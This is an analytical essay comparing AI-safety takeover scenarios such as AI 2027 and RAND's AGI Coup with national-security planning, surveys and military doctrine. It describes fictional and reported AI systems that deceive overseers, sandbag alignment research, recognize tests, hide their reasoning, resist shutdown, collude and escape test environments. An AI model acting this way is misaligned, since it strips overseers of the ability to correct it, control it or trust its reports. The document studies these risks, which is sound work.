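Even security writers who don't want to race to AGI tend to focus first on rival states. Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should try to avoid disaster rather than win, but their plan includes countering adversaries' AI-enabled forces, which they fear could lead to aggression and escalation.

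### How Agent-4 gets its goals

In *AI 2027*, nobody sets out to build an AI that wants power. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how training could produce one by stages.

The AI first learns to predict text, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of writer but gives it no aims of its own. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Misalignment begins when the company rewards it for completing long, difficult tasks. Honesty sometimes gets in the way, so the AI comes to treat convenient misstatements as not really lies, or helpfulness as more important than honesty. It also learns that information, resources and human approval are useful for almost any task. At first it seeks them to be a better assistant. But working out that reason each time uses computing power, so training gradually removes this step, and the AI comes to want these things for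 their own sake.

Agent-3 has reached this point but isn't plotting against anyone. It flatters people, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. OpenBrain catches it less often as training goes on, which could mean it has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more of the same training, while Agent-3 struggles to judge Agent-4's work. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid a shutdown. Individual copies are constantly switched off and don't mind, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company may fight to survive while its employees come and go.

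Agent-4 hides all this mainly by completing most tasks properly, because people would notice a refusal and retrain it. It holds back on research that would lead to its replacement, and on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the problem. It can recognize OpenBrain's tests, which are shorter and simpler than its real work. It also reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, so people can't read its thoughts directly. The safety team builds deliberately misaligned models and finds that its methods can't reliably detect or fix them. This shows that the methods are weak, but not that Agent-4 is misaligned, so the evidence stays inconclusive.

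Several of these steps could turn out differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more hopeful. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would develop.

### The AGI Coup

AI systems take power in only one of RAND's futures, The AGI Coup, which begins with the same kind of race. A few well-funded companies use AI to improve AI until it is clearly superhuman. Companies and armed forces that adopt it cautiously fall behind less cautious ones, so militaries come to rely on it for critical work. The companies' safeguards fail because they were developed too hastily. The AGIs coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people can't turn them off even after noticing that they are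 misbehaving. A coalition controlled by AGIs becomes the dominant power in the world. Humanity survives, unlike in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but has little influence.

Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions behind this future:

1. Capable AI systems can develop goals that conflict with human interests. Experiments have produced systems with unintended goals, and some theoretical work suggests that many kinds of autonomous system would seek power.
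2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail. People tend to defer to automated judgments, especially when they are in a hurry or can't easily check the result. Some companies also plan to have AI systems oversee the design of more advanced ones, and errors could build up from one generation to the next.
3. The AGIs collude. Early research suggests that language models could do this, but not on the scale the scenario requires.
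4. Colluding AGIs can overthrow governments. The team compares this to a military coup but doesn't try to explain how it would happen.

RAND refers readers to *AI 2027* for a more detailed example of collusion. RAND also suggests a scenario without collusion, in which people hand over one function after another because AGI is more efficient, and misaligned systems then use the authority they have been given.

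### Futures that depend on alignment

Misalignment occupies only one cell of RAND's table, but the scenarios in which the United States does best also depend on avoiding it. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, Pavel and colleagues assume that developers can make AGI reliable, which they call a significant assumption. In *The New '90s*, the United States comes out ahead partly because alignment succeeds.

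The same is true of the best future for China. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI gives autocrats the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold, because it is "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". Agent-4 is neither loyal nor truthful, so a dictator who relied on a similar system instead of flattering officials would still be flattered, but much more skillfully.

RAND recognizes in its conclusion that the difficulty of alignment underlies all eight futures. But an official who picked The New '90s as a goal could easily overlook that the same policies might lead to The AGI Coup if alignment failed.

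### Five hard problems

Another RAND framework puts more emphasis on AI agency. In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published a paper on five problems that AGI could create for national security. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

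The five problems are:

- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive military advantage, for example through a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to respond.
- **Systemic shifts in power:** AGI might change the balance more gradually, through economic growth or military reorganization.
- **Weapons for nonexperts:** AGI might teach people without specialist training to make weapons of mass destruction.
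- **Artificial entities with agency:** AGI might act independently enough to count as a player in world affairs.
- **Instability:** The race to build AGI might lead to miscalculation or war, even if nobody succeeds.

The first three problems involve people using AI as a tool. Only the fourth requires the AI to have aims of its own, and the fifth could arise even if AGI never worked. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a later talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. Secrecy is a plausible example. Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from terrorists and spies, but leaves fewer outsiders able to notice that the model is misaligned, as happens with Agent-2's successors in *AI 2027*.

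### Misalignment in military systems

CNAS's *Off Target*, published in March 2026, brings misalignment, the safety forecasters' main concern, into defense planning. Armed forces already have long experience of unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. CNAS argues that misalignment is a different problem, because making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, while a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things will hit them more reliably as it improves.

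A misaligned system can also pass its tests without deceiving anyone. In one experiment, developers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody could have known this from its behavior during training. More advanced models may also recognize when someone is testing them. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

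CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and enemies deliberately create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive enemies and help with the use of force, but only when authorized. Models may also have learned from the many stories in which military AI turns against its operators.

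The proposed remedies resemble those in safety research. CNAS wants agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, and to buy from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. It also warns against penalizing companies whose models reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, since the companies might respond by training the models to hide the intentions rather than by removing them.

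CNAS still wants the United States to adopt AI quickly. It thinks trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI, and that the advantage will go to whichever country can field systems it can rely on. On this view, alignment is a way to compete with China as well as a safety measure.

### What security practitioners fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked American practitioners to rank the dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

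The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews. Of all 111 participants, 87 percent had worked for the U.S. government. The survey had more than 70 questions, including rankings, forecasts and requests for written comments. Participants could receive $150.

When asked for the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72 percent of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with 39 percent each. Adversarial misuse could include a terrorist group using AI to make a virus, as well as misuse by adversary states.

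The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, so they did not dismiss loss of control. Their median date for AGI-like systems was 2032, so distant timelines can't explain their ranking. When asked what kind of AI the country should develop first, only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most likely to become actors in their own right.

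Their estimates of catastrophe were much lower. About a quarter gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, but a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. If the chance of losing control is 33 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent, then only about one in 11 losses of control would lead to catastrophe, even if loss of control caused every catastrophe. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, catastrophe is inevitable once misaligned AIs are running everything. The two groups may therefore disagree less about whether people will lose control than about what would happen next.

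This comparison is rough because "outside human control" could mean anything from a program running uncontrolled on a few servers to The AGI Coup. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

The survey's most striking claim, that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, is weaker than it sounds. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their acceptable level. Of those, 45 percent, or about 25 people, put the risk above their limit. Another 16 percent chose the same range for both, so their risk estimate could have been slightly below their limit.

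Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. This probably makes the national-security community look more worried about AI than it is, but the effect on the ranking of misuse against misalignment is less clear. The order of the options might matter more, since everyone saw them in the same order and people may favor what they see first.

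A proper comparison would require asking AI-safety researchers the same questions. Surveys of AI experts in general are a poor substitute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an MIT survey in which 272 AI experts placed information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI over the next five years. That is close to the practitioners' concerns, but many AI experts don't work on safety, and the finding is about which sectors are vulnerable, not whether misuse is worse than misalignment. *AI 2027* can't represent the whole AI-safety field either, because only a few people wrote it.

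### Which danger should come first

It is reasonable to put adversaries first because hostile governments and criminals already exist, their aims are familiar, and they need only an AI that works as designed. The AGI Coup needs four assumptions to hold. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 41 percent. But the assumptions are not independent, because an AI capable of overthrowing governments would probably also be good at evading oversight and colluding. The quieter route, in which people hand over authority voluntarily, may not need collusion.

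The case for putting misalignment first depends largely on how bad the result would be. A rival state has cities, trade and leaders to protect, so others can deter it or bargain with it. Neither may be possible with an AI whose aims nobody knows. A country can also recover from falling behind a rival, but it might not recover from losing control of its AI. Misalignment undermines the response to adversaries too, because a government that uses AI against its rivals needs that AI to act as intended.

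Two officials who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the United States should race to build AGI, because they may differ on how bad an AI takeover would be. Suppose that if the United States is careful, the leading AI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and a 50 percent chance of being American, with China leading otherwise. Hurrying would raise the chance of an American lead to 70 percent but make alignment less likely. If an official values an aligned American lead at 10, an aligned Chinese lead at 4 and an AI takeover at 0, hurrying is the better choice as long as the chance of alignment stays above 77 percent. If the official instead values a takeover at −100, that threshold rises to 89 percent, about one percentage point below the chance of alignment when the United States is careful.

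In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a system that summarizes documents, but it is much harder to defend for one that can copy itself to other computers or help train its successor. CNAS considers these two abilities the most dangerous in a misaligned model because the damage may be impossible to reverse.

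### How rivalry and misalignment make each other worse

The ranking of the two dangers matters less if each makes the other worse. Competition keeps Agent-4 in use in *AI 2027*, and in *The AGI Coup* it puts cautious companies and armies at a disadvantage. In the survey, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk.

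Misaligned systems could in turn make the rivalry worse. In the race ending's account of 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both militaries respond by giving their AIs more control. Such a system could easily manipulate an official who considered only the Chinese threat, since it could present every request for more authority as a way to keep up with China.

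Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI. Slowing the race would reduce both dangers if the race is the problem, but if ambiguity is, governments might do more good by finding out what each other's systems can do.

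Rivalry might also encourage alignment, as CNAS hopes, because an army gains little from weapons it can't trust. But developers would then have a reason to fix only the failures that customers notice, so a misaligned system like Agent-4, which does excellent work and passes its tests, would still win the contract.

### The escapes of 2026

The survey closed on July 15, 2026. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations disclosed incidents in which AI agents had left test environments or otherwise crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that in these incidents AI hacked from start to finish without human help, deceived people and secretly colluded on difficult tasks.

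The incidents make failed safeguards and collusion, two of RAND's assumptions for The AGI Coup, less speculative. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score, and they want to know exactly what instructions the models received, because a badly written test can make an obedient model look rebellious. An agent that breaks out to finish its assigned task is a serious hazard, but it differs from Agent-4, which stays inside and behaves well because it is planning years ahead.

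The incidents also strengthen the case for worrying about adversaries, because a hostile government could direct an agent with the same skills. Repeating the survey could show whether practitioners now rank loss of control higher or mainly see such agents as a better weapon for adversaries.

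## War, deterrence and allies in AI-safety scenarios

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people keep using a misaligned AI because they are afraid of China. The plot therefore depends on how governments behave as well as on how AI develops. The reviewer in Inference Magazine thought the story had too little alarm about nuclear deterrence and too small a part for other countries.

### What AI 2027 covers and what it leaves out

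Kokotajlo and colleagues mention most of the subjects a defense analyst would ask about, though often in only a sentence or two.

| Subject | What happens in the story | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion in 2026. In August 2027 hawks urge action because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips | Why China never attacks, and what Taiwan or Japan would do |
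| Nuclear deterrence | American officials worry that AI could undermine it. By 2029 both countries have better missiles and better interceptors | Whether either deterrent still works, and what other nuclear powers do |
| Sabotage | American cyberattacks fail because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centers | Chinese sabotage of OpenBrain |
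| Allies | European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them | Any attempt to enforce the demand |
| Bargaining | China's early approaches lead nowhere, and the president later refuses a pause | The terms China offers |

China's restraint is the hardest of these to explain. By November 2027 its leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government, and he has just failed to negotiate a pause, yet he orders no attack. Until August he had a good reason to leave OpenBrain alone, because his spies were stealing its research. After the Americans catch the last spy, China gains much less from OpenBrain's progress and has more reason to sabotage it.

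By the time the hawks call for action, an attack on Taiwan would come too late. Superintelligence arrives four months later, and OpenBrain's existing chips would keep working without new ones from TSMC. A blockade in 2026 would have done far more harm. Timing also limits what America's allies could do. Advanced chips depend on companies in South Korea and the Netherlands as well as Taiwan, so those countries could put pressure on Washington by withholding parts and machines, but only if the takeoff lasted long enough for shortages to matter.

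Kokotajlo and colleagues give more thought to how rivals could disarm without trusting each other. In their proposal, two superintelligences design a successor that will always obey a treaty, and both countries gradually replace their old AIs with it. If one country backs out when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its rival's infrastructure. In the race ending, the successor serves the misaligned AIs that designed it, so the treaty is a sham. The mechanism might work if the designers were aligned.

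### Why a lead might be hard to use

In August 2027, American officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND that this is unlikely if the opponent has nuclear weapons.

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can skip the first step. That is why North Korea, with 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, can deter an American invasion. AGI might make the United States far richer and its drones far better, but China could still destroy American cities.

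To escape nuclear retaliation, the United States would need to destroy China's nuclear weapons before China could use them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 launchers and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. It would destroy them all only about 13 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, at least one launcher would survive about 18 percent of the time. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, so even an extremely capable AI would struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success.

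The defender can also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from other networks, or hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the enemy's country. Russia, worried about American missile defenses, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that doesn't have to get past them.

Fearon complains that some discussions of superintelligence resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. Whatever defense he proposes, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. But he concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons.

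*AI 2027* comes close to this exception. Agent-5 becomes the American government's trusted adviser and makes a deal with the AI that has done the same in Beijing, so it doesn't need to destroy China's missiles. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid mind control and depict only very skilled office politics and lobbying. Fearon's argument is about one state using AGI against another, and he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. He gives OpenBrain's executives good reason to doubt that winning the race would give them control over China, but he doesn't show that the AIs couldn't take over.

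### Why a state might strike anyway

In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues, like Pavel and colleagues, that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more for peace than what it can do. Suppose Chinese leaders think that attacking American data centers has a 30 percent chance of destroying their own government and would otherwise remove the threat. Attacking makes sense to them only if they think waiting is riskier than that. A leader who agreed with Fearon might put the risk of waiting at 5 percent. One persuaded by *AI 2027* might put it at 60 percent and attack, even if Fearon was right.

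Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits this is difficult because companies have strong reasons to exaggerate that potential to investors. He also thinks China might be content to follow the United States and make better use of the results, in which case China would prefer spying to sabotage.

Mueller thinks major wars are the easiest attacks to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Hacking, sabotage and the assassination of researchers are harder to deter, since the attacker may hope to stay hidden. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return may not help much, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker project to cripple a better one.

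Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor, is more worried. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, a forecast similar to the safety forecasters'. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another and the fighting escalates before people understand what is happening. *AI 2027* has no such accident, although both countries hand military decisions to AIs in 2028. By then the AIs have secretly agreed to cooperate, which might prevent a flash war. Two armies using less capable systems without a secret agreement would lack that protection.

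The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is uncertainty about what a rival has. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was very unsure of the other's intentions. Kreps thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one if governments can follow each other's progress. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so she is considering a much longer period of uncertainty than Brundage is.

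*AI 2027* combines speed with secrecy, a dangerous mixture by Kreps's argument. China's last spy reports what Agent-3 can do and how OpenBrain plans to build Agent-4. Once the spy is gone, China has to guess about Agent-5. The security measures that stop further theft may therefore make war more likely, a risk the Americans in the story don't seem to consider.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people who worry about losing control of AI have written about military strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI at the time.

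If one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it whether or not it can control the AI. A country that keeps control may gain weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, while losing control would endanger everyone. Rivals can use insiders to sabotage the training, hack the data center or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. If every country expects this response, none has much to gain from rushing.

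Under MAIM, a country threatens to attack a rival before the rival has harmed anyone, because of what it may be about to build. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, relies instead on the threat to retaliate after an attack. For the MAIM threat to work, a country has to know how far its rival has got, and its sabotage has to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate, be more open about their AI projects and keep large data centers away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

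In *AI 2027*, the milder forms of sabotage fail against China's disconnected site, leaving the Pentagon with a plan for bombing. Intelligence also goes out of date quickly. OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September 2027 and is using Agent-5 by November, so a spy's report that took two months to reach Beijing would describe an outdated system.

RAND researchers, including Mueller, replied to the proposal soon after it appeared. One reply, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the result would be "a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions", because intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war and there is no obvious point at which to attack. It adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck might be able to block the strike, so the threat could fail when it was needed most.

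Mueller himself warns in his Perry World House paper that a preventive attack by the United States or China on the other could trigger a major war, which deterrence is supposed to prevent. The Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller later proposed would make the AI industry more resilient, whereas MAIM requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable, so a government could hardly apply both to the same data center.

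Defenders of MAIM argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the tension comes from building superintelligence, which a rival might treat as an act of war whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine. They hope that agreed limits and other stabilizing measures would make the existing urge to sabotage more predictable. They are probably right that the urge doesn't depend on the doctrine, since officials in *AI 2027* plan to bomb data centers without mentioning MAIM. But sabotage is predictable only if both sides can see when someone crosses a limit, and the defenders' case is weakest on that point.

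### Why AI is hard to inspect

American diplomats in *AI 2027* consider a treaty and note that large data centers are hard to miss. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, explain in the Perry World House collection why finding the data centers might not be enough. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but AI has so many uses that an inspector who could verify what it was doing might also learn military and commercial secrets. The same system may also plan deliveries one day and drone attacks the next. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

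They recommend a cartel of leading countries and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Long-range missiles offer a partial precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed them much like rockets for launching satellites. Both countries later moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

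This would help with drones but not with Agent-4, a company's research system that is dangerous before any army uses it. The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* covers both civilian and military training, so inspectors have to see both but don't have to tell them apart.

Brundage is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe because chips can be counted and each can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors could ask a country to account for its total computing power. If it could explain 97 percent, they could estimate how large a secret project the remaining 3 percent could support, but they would still need to verify the explanations.

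### Whether defenses would stand still

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly where they are today. Yet in the scenario, the same technology has cured most diseases by 2029.

Buterin's main example is the biological attack in the race ending. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below, and outbreaks would die out. But he gives a range of 10-fold to 20-fold. At 10-fold, measles would still spread, and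 an AI could design something worse.

Buterin argues that even an imperfect defense might deter an AI from attacking. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from an attack that only partly succeeds, so a high probability of even partial failure might be enough to deter it. This fits *AI 2027* rather well, since Consensus-1 puts off its attack to be sure of winning. Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers could use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and officials could use their own AI to check what a more persuasive one tells them.

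Kokotajlo answered in comments on a LessWrong copy of the essay, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their competitors, though he concedes that the story doesn't specify this. Nearly all the AIs developing the new medicines and sensors would then be working toward the same misaligned goals. No official could get a trustworthy second opinion, because the only comparable AI would be China's, which is also misaligned. Kokotajlo agrees that good defenses might prevent a sudden total defeat, but he argues that a country such as France could protect its power grid and still lose to an army of robots built by the two largest economies.

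But France has nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues that a nuclear power doesn't need to win on the battlefield. Consensus-1 may not care about cities, but it needs data centers and factories. A French threat to destroy them might work in early 2029, when most are in a limited number of special zones. It would be much less convincing in 2030, after the robot economy has spread around the world. *AI 2027* does not discuss such a threat.

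Buterin's defenses depend on someone outside the leading project having an AI that is both capable and trustworthy. A closer race among companies, which Lifland now considers more likely, would help make such an AI capable but not necessarily trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that several misaligned AIs could join forces against people. Tom Davidson replied that one of them might do better by informing on the others. Kokotajlo and Buterin both oppose relying on a single dominant AI, but Kokotajlo prefers international regulation because he thinks attackers will generally have the advantage.

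### The Chinese project that had not appeared

In "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 episode of *AI 2027*, almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the site at Tianwan. In August 2026 the forecasters checked and concluded that no such consolidation seemed to have happened. They acknowledged that they aren't China experts, but thought they would probably have heard about it. Their estimate that China had about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power still looked reasonable.

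*AI 2027* may be wrong only about the timing of China's consolidation, which it places about 15 months after publication. If events are moving at 75 percent of the story's pace, the consolidation should take 20 months, which would be around December 2026. In the story, China consolidates because it sees how fast American AI is improving, so slower American progress should delay the decision. But if CNAS is right that China cares more about spreading useful AI through its economy, the consolidation may never come.

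That would also change the American half of the plot. The collective keeps DeepCent only two months behind and protects it from American cyberattacks. That narrow lead is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. With a year's lead, the committee could shelve Agent-4 for several months without falling behind, and might well vote to do so. But it would have to know about the lead, and governments have often overestimated their rivals.

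### When military detail stops mattering

Safety forecasters can reply that superintelligence would make most of this irrelevant. It might invent weapons that nobody has thought of, and detailed knowledge of existing forces, such as the exact number of China's submarines, would then be useless.

This is a good reply for the last part of the race ending. By late 2029, AIs control both countries' armed forces and direct a robot economy that no human army could defeat, so more detail about aircraft carriers wouldn't change the outcome.

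The reply doesn't work for the months before December 2027, when people still command the armed forces and an ordinary missile can destroy a data center however capable the AI inside it is. Whether China would launch one and whether allies could force a pause depend on existing weapons and governments, and the answers determine whether anyone gets to build a superintelligence.

It also does not fully work for 2028, because even a superintelligence needs time to build factories. In the story, mass production of robots takes about a year. Until then, the superintelligence has to rely mainly on existing forces and on its influence over their commanders.

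The gaps would matter more in a slower takeoff. Lifland's April 2026 forecasts imply a takeoff of three years or more, instead of nine months. Over that longer period, a blockade of Taiwan could keep new chips from reaching American data centers, and the Dutch and South Korean governments would have time to use their leverage.

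## Inside the AI companies, a gap in security scenarios

Defense analysts may say too little about AI companies, even if safety forecasters say too little about armies and allies. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a committee vote about one company's model. Security scenarios contain few such moments. A critic could say that they treat an AI company as a black box that produces a model whenever the plot requires one, or as an extension of its home country.

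### How RAND and CNAS write about companies

RAND's Cold War 2 scenario largely leaves out the AI companies. Pavel and colleagues write that "both nations are able to develop roughly equivalent AGI", although they say elsewhere that private firms lead American AI development. CNAS bases one phase of *Superpowers and AGI* on which state "possesses AGI". But if an American company built AGI, the company would have it first, and the government would have to ask, pay or compel the company to share it.

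Other RAND futures give companies a larger role. In The New '90s, they build AGI "in an unprecedentedly close partnership" with Washington, and in The AGI Coup, they rush and leave the safeguards too weak. Pavel and colleagues call relations between states and private industry a key determinant of the outcome. They also asked interviewees what would happen if companies led AI development and the government struggled to understand or influence it.

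Although RAND doesn't generally treat companies as extensions of the state, it doesn't show what happens inside them. Nobody in The AGI Coup argues about whether to slow down, and a reader can't tell whose decision might have prevented the disaster.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The same decision can look different in each. If China is eight months behind, delaying a model by two months does the United States little harm, but the company could lose its lead to an American competitor. An analyst who considers only the race between countries would expect more caution than the company is likely to show.

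### The months before a release

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, including ones it has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing organization Apollo Research, expect companies to use their most advanced systems before anyone else does. They write that governance of this use "appears absent". A company could spend months using a model to write code, run experiments and train a successor before any customer saw it.

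Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. They consider such hidden models both America's greatest technological advantage and an overlooked vulnerability. Acharya also co-wrote RAND's eight futures, so the omission of unreleased models there probably has more to do with the short format than with ignorance.

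In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from the public. Outsiders at least knew the model existed. If a company kept quiet about a similar model, governments and software makers would have no reason to hurry their repairs.

IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the leading company, for example by giving it an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls this risk speculative, but it should still interest people who study the balance of power, because the company would gain power relative to its own government as well as foreign ones.

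### Who can stop a model

Suppose a safety researcher notices that a model seems to be hiding something. If the head of safety can pause training on suspicion, the company loses a few weeks. If only the chief executive can, the researcher has to persuade someone with strong reasons to continue. If safety staff see only test results, not what the model does in its daily work, the researcher may never notice the problem.

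Competition makes it harder for an AI company to pause development. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. If OpenBrain stopped all progress for six weeks to investigate Agent-4, both would overtake it. In the original story, where DeepCent is two months behind, the same pause would still leave OpenBrain two or three weeks ahead.

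Several resignations in 2026 showed outsiders some of this pressure. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI left in the same week. Both published statements raising safety concerns, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that people inside and outside the industry shared Coxon's worries about AI eluding human control.

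Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

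If Coxon is right, the two companies need different remedies. Better evidence of danger might change decisions at a company that underestimates the risk. It would do less at a company that already recognizes the risk but believes it has to keep up with competitors. A binding rule for all competitors might work better there. A scenario that treats "the AI industry" as a single actor omits this difference.

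Coxon's account is one person's judgment, and he worked on training models, not on safety. Outsiders are more likely to hear about a resignation than about a training run that a manager quietly stopped, so the public record may make the companies look worse than they are.

Putting the government in charge wouldn't remove the problem, because the director of a government project would also be racing to win, and someone would need the authority to say no. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the US government merged AGI development into one project under its direct control. The safeguards it proposes include internal audits and a separate group to monitor risks.

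### Security and what officials hear

RAND's futures cover model-weight security better than any other issue inside AI companies. In The Wild Frontier, thieves may steal the weights, and in The New '90s, the government may impose strict cybersecurity on the companies. But neither future describes how secure the companies are now.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters judged that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of OpenBrain's security in *AI 2027* because neither company was yet secure against current AI agents. The forecasters weren't sure how to fit such agents into RAND's security levels, and thought the companies might do better on a test of weight security alone. Agents are hard to classify because those a company uses for research already have some of an insider's access. IFP wants defense and intelligence agencies to help agree on guidelines for protecting weights and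 test them in a government facility.

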